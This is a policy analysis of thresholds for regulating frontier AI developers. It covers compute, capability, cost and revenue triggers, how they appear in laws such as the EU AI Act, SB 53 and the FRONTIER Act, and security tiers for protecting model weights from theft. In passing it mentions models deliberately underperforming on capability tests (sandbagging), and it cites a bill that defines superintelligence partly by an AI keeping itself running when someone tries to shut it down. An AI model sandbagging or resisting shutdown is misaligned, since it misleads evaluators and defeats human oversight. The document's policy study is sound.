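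Capability tests are hard to use as a threshold, partly because the results arrive only during or after training, when a thief may already want the weights. Researchers have tried to forecast capabilities, but Heim and Koessler consider the forecasts unreliable because they differ so much from one another. Thorough tests also take specialists a lot of work, and an outside body needs access to the model to check the results.

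Tests are also open to dispute. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answers considerably. A developer may choose easy tests or ask the questions badly, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but Bommasani points out that scientists do not agree on what those are.

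Showing that a model lacks a capability is especially hard. Suppose evaluators ask a model 20 times to carry out an attack and it fails each time. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of seven would still fail all 20 times about 5% of the time, and an attacker who can try a thousand times would find such a model very useful. Even that estimate assumes that the evaluators gave the model instructions as good as an attacker's.

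Ball and Ramakrishnan think that the main task of AI regulation, at least for now, is to find out which properties of models are dangerous and how to recognise them. A rule that applies only after a model has shown a dangerous property cannot help much with this, because it collects no information until someone has already recognised the danger. This is a good reason to start with a trigger that is easier to measure, but not a reason to avoid using tests later to decide how much protection a model needs.

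Some companies use effective compute, a measure between compute and capability. It is the compute a model would have needed with older algorithms to perform as well as it does. If a developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations and its methods are four times as efficient as those of a reference model, the effective compute is 2 × 10^25 operations. The measure accounts for better algorithms, but someone must first decide which kind of performance to compare. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation because outsiders can't easily check the result. They think it suits companies' internal use better.

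### Training cost and number of users

Training cost follows compute closely. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a leading chip rents for $1.80 an hour. A threshold in dollars is easier for the public to understand and exempts cheap projects. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, included a $100 million threshold for that reason.

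Training costs are harder to compare between developers than counts of operations. A company that makes its own chips may record half the cost of a competitor that rents them for an identical run. The figure also depends on which expenses are counted. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, which left out earlier research and experiments. A cost threshold also weakens over time. The amount of computation a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so each year developers can train more powerful models while staying below the same $100 million threshold.

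The number of users is the best of these measures for some kinds of harm. If a popular model gives bad medical advice or stops working, the damage depends on how many people rely on it. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The number of users is close to useless for theft, because a newly trained model has no outside users and may be the most capable one in the world. A user threshold would also give a developer a reason to keep such a model in-house, where fewer outsiders would know about it. The developer of an open-weight model may not know how many users it has, because people run their own copies.

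### Regulating the company instead of the model

Because of the problems with measuring compute, Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to large AI developers as organisations. A company would come under the rules if, for example, it spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. Financial regulators similarly often supervise the bank as a whole because its products change too quickly for separate rules.

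This approach has advantages for security. A company that spent enough last year is already under the rules when it starts its next model, whatever training method it uses. Officials don't have to decide whether abandoned branches count towards each model's total. The rules can also address risks that no threshold for models covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the theft of secret algorithms, which could help the thief build a powerful model cheaply, and the possibility that insiders might sabotage a company's safety systems.

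It also keeps the number of regulated parties small. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies in the United States that develop the most advanced systems. By contrast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Officials may protect the public better by knowing ten companies well than by receiving paperwork about 165 models.

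The California Report warns that thresholds based on a developer's size can miss important companies, such as DeepSeek, and may catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. Even OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively small by headcount. This objection is strong against headcount and total revenue but weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to measure spending on AI research, because a supermarket chain with enormous sales may spend very little on it.

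Thresholds based on company size can exempt a small firm that holds a dangerous model. A start-up with 30 employees and a research budget of $20 million might train a model able to help design a pathogen, perhaps by learning from a larger model's answers. If the threshold were $500 million in annual spending, the start-up would have no duty to guard the weights, even though a thief could do as much harm with them as with a large company's weights. The case for regulating large companies, like Transformer's defence of compute thresholds, is strongest when a capability first appears and weakens as the capability spreads.

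The example shows that a rule for large companies needs another way to cover small ones, such as a capability test or designation. It does not show that compute is a better measure, because the start-up might fall below a compute threshold too. A related gap, which is easier to close, arises when a large developer gives a copy of its weights to a small hosting company. The law can make the developer responsible for protecting that copy wherever it goes.

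### The case for a revenue threshold

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) prefers revenue to compute as the measure. It has a financial interest in the choice because it invests in AI start-ups, which a revenue threshold would often exempt. The case for revenue is still worth considering because companies already calculate their revenue, accountants already audit it, and it is a fair guide to who can afford lawyers and security staff. A start-up that raises money for one large training run could exceed a compute threshold long before it had any income to pay for compliance.

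Revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for security, but it is only weakly related to the harm the developer could cause. A company can hold very capable weights before it sells anything. In September 2024 Safe Superintelligence, a three-month-old company with no product, raised $1 billion from investors that included a16z. A revenue threshold would have exempted it regardless of what it went on to build. Investors who can put $1 billion into a company can also pay for locks, guards and a security team, so low revenue does not show that a developer cannot afford security.

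If a small firm has a dangerous model, its revenue is a better guide to how much help it needs paying for security than to whether it should have to protect the weights. A regulator could require the same protection from every developer whose model shows dangerous capabilities in testing, and give those with low revenue free advice or a subsidised audit. The US government has offered similar help to small defence contractors.

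The effect of combining revenue with compute depends on whether the law joins them with "and" or "or". If duties apply only to developers with high compute and high revenue, a small firm is exempt whenever either figure is low. If either is enough, a small firm is exempt only when both are low, and the rule also catches large companies that merely use AI. The "and" rule suits expensive duties that a start-up could not carry out. The "or" rule, with AI research spending in place of total revenue, suits inexpensive duties such as notifying the regulator.

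### The measures compared

The table rates how well each measure suits a rule meant to prevent the theft of dangerous models. The ratings for compute, capability and number of users largely follow Heim and Koessler's, but the number of users gets a lower rating here because a model can be stolen before it is released.

| Measure | Relation to harm | Timing | Cost of measuring | Outside verification | What developers may do to stay below |
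|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium, and weaker as training methods change | Before training | Low once counting rules exist | Good, through suppliers of chips and cloud services | Train less capable models, or use methods that do not count |
| Tested capability | Closest of the six | During or after training | High | Difficult without access to the model | Remove the capability, or test badly |
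| Training cost | Medium, and weaker as prices fall | Before training, as an estimate | Low to medium | Requires the company's accounts | Use cheaper chips, or record costs elsewhere |
| AI research spending | Indirect; misses small firms with dangerous models | Before training, from the previous year's accounts | Medium | Requires an audit and a definition of AI research | Split the company, or relabel spending |
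| Revenue | Weak | Often after the model exists | Low | Good, through existing audits | Delay sales, or split the company |
| Number of users | Weak for theft, strong for failures of popular models | After release | Low, except for open-weight models | Medium | Keep the model in-house |

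## Setting the number: compute thresholds in AI law

Nearly all AI laws that use a compute threshold set it at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The European Union's strictest duties on models start at the lower number, while American lawmakers and the South Korean government have chosen the higher one. Several laws add a second condition, such as a minimum revenue.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Second condition | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
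|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the government about training plans, protection of the weights and safety tests | No longer in force since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | 10^23, from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines | The model can generate language, images or video | Technical documentation and a copyright policy | In force since August 2025 |
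| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | None | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
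| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, from a government decree | Advanced technology and a serious potential effect on life, safety or basic rights | Assess and reduce risks, and respond to incidents | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending for the heavier duties | Publish reports on models and report incidents; frameworks and audits for larger developers | Before a House committee |
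| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | None | Submit models for federal testing before release | Proposed in 2025; not law |

The revenue condition in California's law affects how much a developer must do, not whether the law applies. Companies that train a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical incidents, whatever they earn. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, wrongly describes the law as covering only the companies with high revenue.

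Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which CSIS found similar to the California and New York laws, except that it requires evaluation by an outside party. A Massachusetts bill combines 10^26 with the same $500 million. Utah's HB 286 also combined them, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Michigan's HB 4668 has no compute threshold. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computation for one model and more than $100 million on models over the previous year.

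A July 2026 revision of the AI Act left the European compute thresholds unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a general law on AI. States were still legislating in its absence on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, bill record for *FRONTIER Act*). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared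 Committee this Summer*).

The sponsors have since disagreed over state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version a state could presumably set a lower compute threshold than the federal one. Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month and that Trahan might proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

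Other proposals rely on capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI. The bill defines such AI partly by its ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes regular outside assessments for developers "above specified capability thresholds" but leaves policymakers to specify them. OpenAI would have to follow such a law, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set. The earlier objections to capability thresholds apply to both proposals, since someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it.

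### How lawmakers arrived at 10^25 and 10^26

The threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required the commerce department to define which models developers had to report, and set 10^26 as the threshold until it did. The order included no calculation to support that number. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore exempted every model known to be on the market and would have applied to later models trained with at least five times as much compute as GPT-4.

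The order's lower threshold, 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, at least reflects a view about harm. These models can help design proteins or pathogens, but they take much less computation than chatbots, so the general threshold would have exempted them all. In early 2024 Epoch AI estimated that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times the lower threshold. But the order did not explain why a biological model becomes a concern at 10^23 rather than at a tenth or ten times that amount.

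The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold. Negotiators added one in late 2023, and CSIS reports that they used the American order, issued around the same time, as a benchmark. They set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission explained in December 2023 that this covered the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It added that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough, so it was reasonable to ask more of their developers.

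The American threshold is ten times the European one because the Europeans wanted to cover the largest existing models, while the Americans set their number above those models. The gap does not come from different estimates of the danger.

State legislators then borrowed the American number. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the first version of California's SB 1047, from February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, among others. After Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 53 kept the number, and so did New York's final law and most of the bills since. The number is thus still in use after the end of the order it came from, much as the 12,500-pound limit passed from aviation law into aircraft security. Sharing a number helps companies that operate in several states, because they can count their training operations once and know whether they exceed the threshold in each.

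### What a threshold based on harm would need

The American laws and bills define the harm they are meant to prevent quite precisely. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The state laws use similar figures. But no published calculation connects 50 deaths to 10^26 operations, whereas the drone task force used a formula to derive its 250-gram weight threshold from the effect of a blow to the head.

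A regulator could base the threshold on tests of existing models. Suppose evaluators tested 40 models of different sizes, and the smallest one able to give an amateur serious help with a pathogen had taken 4 × 10^25 operations to train. A regulator who wanted a fourfold safety margin would then set the threshold at 10^25. Other researchers could repeat the tests on newer models to see whether that number still held. The tests would be expensive, and the result would still depend on a judgement about what counts as serious help, but critics would know which assumption to dispute.

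In 2023 such tests were barely possible, and a threshold based on the largest models of the day was a reasonable start. When a first filter leads only to notification and testing, the regulator mainly needs a number that covers the largest models without including more than officials can examine. The number needs stronger justification when it also determines who must protect model weights, because a useful model can attract thieves even if it is not among the largest of its generation.

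The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. When changing a threshold, they would have to set it where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't. If the smallest dangerous model turned out to be below 10^26, a lower threshold would meet that criterion better, but officials could not set one.

### How money became a second condition

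Legislators added a cost condition to the compute threshold because they feared burdening small companies. The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that price, the cost condition was the stricter of the two, and a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

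New York's drafters at first used the same pair of numbers. They also added a category for models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computation cost at least $5 million. CSIS links this addition to the attention the Chinese company DeepSeek drew in January 2025, when it released its R1 model and smaller models distilled from it. The drafters later removed the category. CSIS suggests they realised that other techniques might also produce small, powerful models, which a rule naming only distillation would miss. Removing the category made the law simpler but left it with no special provision for such models.

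Both states eventually replaced the model's cost with the developer's revenue as a criterion. Obernolte and Trahan also used revenue in their June 2026 discussion draft, which placed binding duties on companies that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists another difference from the state laws: the draft added a revenue condition to the basic category of frontier developer.

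A blog post on the later bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls the resulting exemption for rich laboratories without sales the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, replaced the single revenue condition with three tiers:

- Every developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
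- A developer that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed organisation to assess it continuously. The blog post counts roughly five such companies.

The first tier has no revenue condition, so the post concludes that the bill closes the loophole, but the bill closes only part of it. Only companies in the second tier have to write a safety framework, which must describe how they protect their model weights, and that tier requires revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the first tier. It would have to report a theft of its weights, which the bill counts as a critical incident, but would have no duty under the bill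 to prevent one. Dropping the $50 million revenue condition would fix this and would hardly burden small companies, because none of them spends $1 billion on AI.

The spending test is otherwise well designed. It counts money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however the company's accountants classify it, and adds up the spending of affiliated companies. This makes the test harder to escape by relabelling costs or splitting the company. Because the test uses a three-year window, one year of low spending does not move a developer out of its tier.

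### Which models are above the thresholds

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 operations, about the scale of GPT-4. In 2023 the European threshold was meant to cover one or two models. CSIS, also using Epoch AI's data, gives lower figures for May 2026, with three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around 15 between 10^25 and 10^26.

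The actual total cannot have fallen, because a finished model's training compute does not shrink. The two counts probably use different inclusion rules. The later one covers only the most notable models, and Epoch AI may have left out some whose compute it could not firmly estimate.

By CSIS's figures, the EU threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one, and only OpenAI and xAI have trained a model above 10^26. This is not a reliable list of who must obey the California law. It includes no models by Anthropic, whose Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own and led the White House to consider government review of models before release. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their training compute, and there are no reliable public estimates, so the figures may well leave out some models above 10^26.

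In late August 2026, the European Commission sent requests for information to AI companies, including Chinese ones, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean that it suspects a violation. But the group is much larger than the handful of developers that American lawmakers have in mind.

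### Counting operations from parameters and data

A developer can estimate a model's training compute with the rule of thumb from the previous section, 6 × N × D. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training data. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

In many recent models N has to be the number of active parameters. These models, called mixtures of experts, consist of many parts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token. Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so

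6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24

Kimi K2's training compute is less than a third of the European threshold for systemic risk. Counting all trillion parameters by mistake would give about 9 × 10^25 and place the model far above that threshold. Its compute is still 30 times 10^23, so it counts as a general-purpose model in Europe and its developer has the lighter duties.

How much more data such a model could take depends on its active size. A model with 49 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 operations after

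10^25 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

A model trained on 30 trillion tokens using 8.8 × 10^24 operations would be exempt from the stricter duties, while the same model trained on 35 trillion tokens would use 1.03 × 10^25 and be covered. Nobody could tell which of the two was more dangerous. Every threshold has such borderline cases, but a developer can choose which side of a compute threshold its model falls on by deciding when to stop training.

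### Counting operations from chips and time

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × running time × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. At full speed, 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 990 trillion operations per second, would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. At 35% utilisation the total is 9 × 10^24, below the European threshold, and at 45% it is 1.2 × 10^25, above it.

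A cloud company's bill shows the number of chips and the rental time, but not necessarily the utilisation. An outside checker with only the bill could establish that this run stayed below 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but not whether it crossed 10^25. The method works much better for excluding small projects. A university group that rented 50 chips for the same two months cannot have used more than 2.6 × 10^23 operations, even at full utilisation.

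Thresholds also differ in the type of operation they count. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the 2023 executive order counted integer operations, which use whole numbers, as well as floating-point ones. The FRONTIER Act does the same, while the AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations. The difference has little effect for now because developers still train almost entirely with floating-point numbers, but the American wording would keep them from avoiding the threshold by switching to integer operations.

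### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The rule of thumb fits pre-training, in which a model reads each token of existing text. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write the answers from which it learns. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it about six, or eight in all. If Moonshot AI had put Kimi K2 through reinforcement learning on 5 trillion tokens of its own answers (a figure invented for this example), that would have added

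8 × (32 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24

or more than 40% of the pre-training total. The model would reach 10^25 only after about 27 trillion such tokens. Laws that left out reinforcement learning would therefore undercount recent models, though in this example the omission would not change the outcome.

The EU and American texts both count reinforcement learning toward the compute total. A recital in the AI Act asks developers to count the compute from everything they do before release to enhance the model's capabilities, which is broad enough to include reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act bill explicitly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. California's law has nearly the same wording.

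The recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the American wording doesn't mention it. A developer could argue that running an old model to write textbooks for a new one doesn't count as part of the new one's training run. This omission could be large for distillation, because the small model's abilities come from outputs that someone else's computation produced. Congress could settle the question by adding synthetic data to the list in the bill.

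### When someone modifies another company's model

Many companies train an existing model further, so lawmakers also have to decide when those companies become responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

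For Kimi K2, the one-third cutoff is about 10^24 operations. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own records might use 10^20, far below the cutoff. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so its cutoff is 1.3 × 10^25. A company would have to do more training than the whole European threshold before it took on Meta's duties for the new version. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications at the time were likely to reach a third of the original model's training compute.

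This protects ordinary users of AI from duties they could not carry out. But the fraction is an even weaker guide to danger than compute in general, for the same reason. Removing a model's safety training takes a tiny share of the original compute, and teaching it a specialised skill from a small, well-chosen set of examples can too. A company could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous with far less than a third of that compute.

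The FRONTIER Act has no such fraction. Its definition adds later modifications to the original training run, so if one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result seems to be a frontier model. The bill is less clear about who the developer is. It defines a frontier developer as an organisation that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, which might mean the second company alone. Read very broadly, the definition could also include anyone who fine-tunes a model already above 10^26, even for a few hundred dollars. The bill requires the commerce department to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could solve the problem if they include a minimum amount of compute.

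### Who checks the figures

Training compute is an attractive threshold partly because outsiders could verify it, but no government yet has the technical means to do so. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and US rules and the UK's voluntary testing scheme all relied on figures from developers, with no independent way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed all their training runs.

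The 2023 executive order also required reports on large computer clusters, which was a step towards outside checks. It covered clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and a fast internal network. Such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, at full speed, and in about a month at 40% utilisation. Officials could have used a list of these clusters to see where a very large run could take place, even if the developer had not reported it, but the requirement ended with the order.

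Ansari's review covers 20 possible mechanisms, and several of those for monitoring already exist in some form:

- Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. They don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can divide a run among several providers.
- Software can recognise AI training from a computer cluster's use of power and network capacity. In one set of tests it was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work.
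- Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, though not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

Even with 95% accuracy, the software would raise mostly false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs on a cloud service are AI training, and that the software is equally accurate for both kinds of job. It would find 95 of the 100, but would also flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one flagged job in six would be AI training, and few of those would be near a legal threshold. Inspectors could use the software to decide where to look, but not to prove that a developer broke the law.

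Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Until then, regulators rely mainly on the threat of punishment or exposure to deter false reports. In Europe the Commission can demand documents and, since August 2026, fine a company that supplies incorrect information. California protects employees who report serious dangers, and an engineer on a large training run would know roughly how many chips it used. These deterrents probably work well on a large company with many staff and much to lose. They are weaker for a small or foreign developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations when it used 1.1 ×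 10^25. That figure would look plausible, and a regulator without access to the developer's training records could not disprove it.

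## Attaching security duties to compute and capability tiers

A threshold determines which developers must protect their model weights, but not how well. Protection against a foreign intelligence service costs far more than protection against an amateur hacker, and few models need it. Regulators can therefore base the required level of protection on training compute, on the capabilities a model shows in testing, or on both.

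### Three tiers in RAND's illustrative regime

Mitch and colleagues sketch a hypothetical regime of this kind, called SAFE-AI. Congress would have to create it by law, and an institute in the commerce department would run it. It sorts developers into three tiers by training compute:

| Tier | Training compute | Security duties | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Above 10^26 FLOP | Baseline standards, plus a plan to defend against nation-states | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
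| Medium risk | 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | A plan to meet baseline standards | Yearly audits |
| Low risk | Below 10^23 FLOP | Registration and baseline standards | Self-certification |

The baseline standards would prescribe specific controls. The extra standards for the top tier would require outcomes, such as keeping foreign governments from copying or altering the weights, and let the developer choose its methods. Government specialists would attack the developer's systems in a penetration test to find weaknesses.

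Developers in the lowest tier still have to register their models, meet baseline standards and report serious security incidents within 72 hours, like everyone else. The main duty they avoid is the audit. Replacing it with self-certification saves money, though self-certification worked poorly for US defence contractors.

The relief may also be too small. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, so the lowest tier would include student projects. Mitch and colleagues describe the regime as covering only general-purpose models above a risk threshold, which suggests they intend some lower limit, but their tiers don't include one. They also suggest a demanding baseline, roughly strong enough to withstand organised criminals, although a registration form would be enough for a model that can do nothing dangerous.

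The proposed fines would be weak against developers whose revenue is low relative to their AI spending. A developer that breaks the rules would first get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day. To avoid ruining anyone, Mitch and colleagues would cap the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. At that rate, the cap for a company with $500 million in revenue is $10 million, so the daily fines would add nothing, and a rich laboratory with no revenue would pay no fine. The regulator could still suspend the laboratory's training runs or publicize its failure, but a cap based on AI spending would make the fines effective too.

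### RAND's five security levels

The suggested baseline comes from an earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study sorts attacks into five categories by the resources and skill behind them. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against one category and all the weaker ones:

- SL1: amateurs
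- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: organised cybercriminals and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the leading cyber powers
- SL5: operations to which the most capable of those powers give top priority.

To decide which defences belong at which level, the researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. Eight attacks were probably infeasible for the three weaker categories but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones, so defences against them are needed only from SL4 upwards.

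The levels show that "defence against nation-states" may or may not include stopping a theft that a government has made a priority. Mitch and colleagues propose a baseline drawn from SL3 and a top tier drawn from SL3 and SL4. A developer could therefore meet every duty in the top tier and still have its weights stolen in this way. Preventing such a theft would take SL5, and the first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Requiring SL4 first is probably realistic, but lawmakers should not assume that it keeps out every state.

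A level also doesn't guarantee safety against repeated attacks, since the experts scored the chance that a single operation would succeed. If a developer's defences stop 95% of operations and 20 attackers try independently, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one gets through. A model that many groups want may therefore need stronger protection than an obscure one with the same capabilities.

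### Duties in force in California and Europe

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework that covers their cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A model that customers can use online but not download still has unreleased weights, so the provision covers most commercial models. Developers must publish and implement the framework (CalMatters, digest of the bill) and update it at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

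The law does not set a minimum level of protection. A developer could apparently comply by describing defences good enough only for SL2, as long as it used them. Publication puts some pressure on developers, because customers and journalists can compare their promises. But detailed descriptions of defences would help attackers, so the published versions will probably be vague about the parts that matter most.

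*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should let agencies set binding standards, including minimum safety measures. The group preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators had passed, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The final law instead relies on a published framework, much as California's SB 53 does.

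The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* shows developers one way to provide it, but the code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Each company that signs the code must set a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, along with any others the company expects. The code therefore leaves companies to judge whether to prepare for foreign governments, whereas Mitch and colleagues would require this of every developer in their top tier. Among the measures in the full text, reproduced by Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, are:

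- a register of every device and place that holds a copy of the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- a check at least every six months of who has access
- background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights
- limits on how fast data can leave the systems that use the weights
- outside security reviews if the company lacks the expertise to check itself.

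Companies may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may add protection in stages as a model becomes more capable. Even the register is harder to maintain than it sounds. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

Limits on outgoing data work because the largest models fill terabytes of storage. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the network limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, a thief needs about 18 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. Copying a 16-gigabyte model would take less than four hours. Small models are harder to protect in this way, which is a problem for tiers based on compute if small models become dangerous.

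Small and medium-sized companies may send the European authorities a less detailed report on each model. The security commitment rightly contains no similar relief.

### Models weaker than an open-weight one

The European code has a different kind of exemption, under which a developer need not apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Similarly, a US export rule issued in January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The government rescinded the rule that May.

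According to the RAND study on weights, guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The exemption follows from this, since stealing a model adds little to the danger if the thief can download a better one for free. In the test p × H × e > C, H should therefore be only the extra harm that the theft makes possible. Suppose attackers could do $1 billion of damage with a stolen model and $950 million with the best open-weight model. The theft adds $50 million. If they could do $1.1 billion with the open-weight model, the theft adds nothing.

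Rules usually exempt things that can do little damage, such as aircraft below a weight limit. Under the code, however, a model could be exempt even if it could help to build a weapon, because an equally dangerous model is already available. That is a sound reason not to spend money on guarding the weights, but it does not show that the model is safe.

The word "inferior" also needs a definition. A model might be worse than an open-weight one at mathematics, programming and translation but better at designing viruses. Averaging its test scores would make it exempt, although a thief interested in viruses would gain a lot by stealing it. Another part of the code is stricter. To treat a model as similarly safe to an older one, a developer must show that it scores at most negligibly higher on tests of both general and dangerous capabilities, and must allow for errors in the tests. Applying the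 same comparison to the security exemption would close most of this gap.

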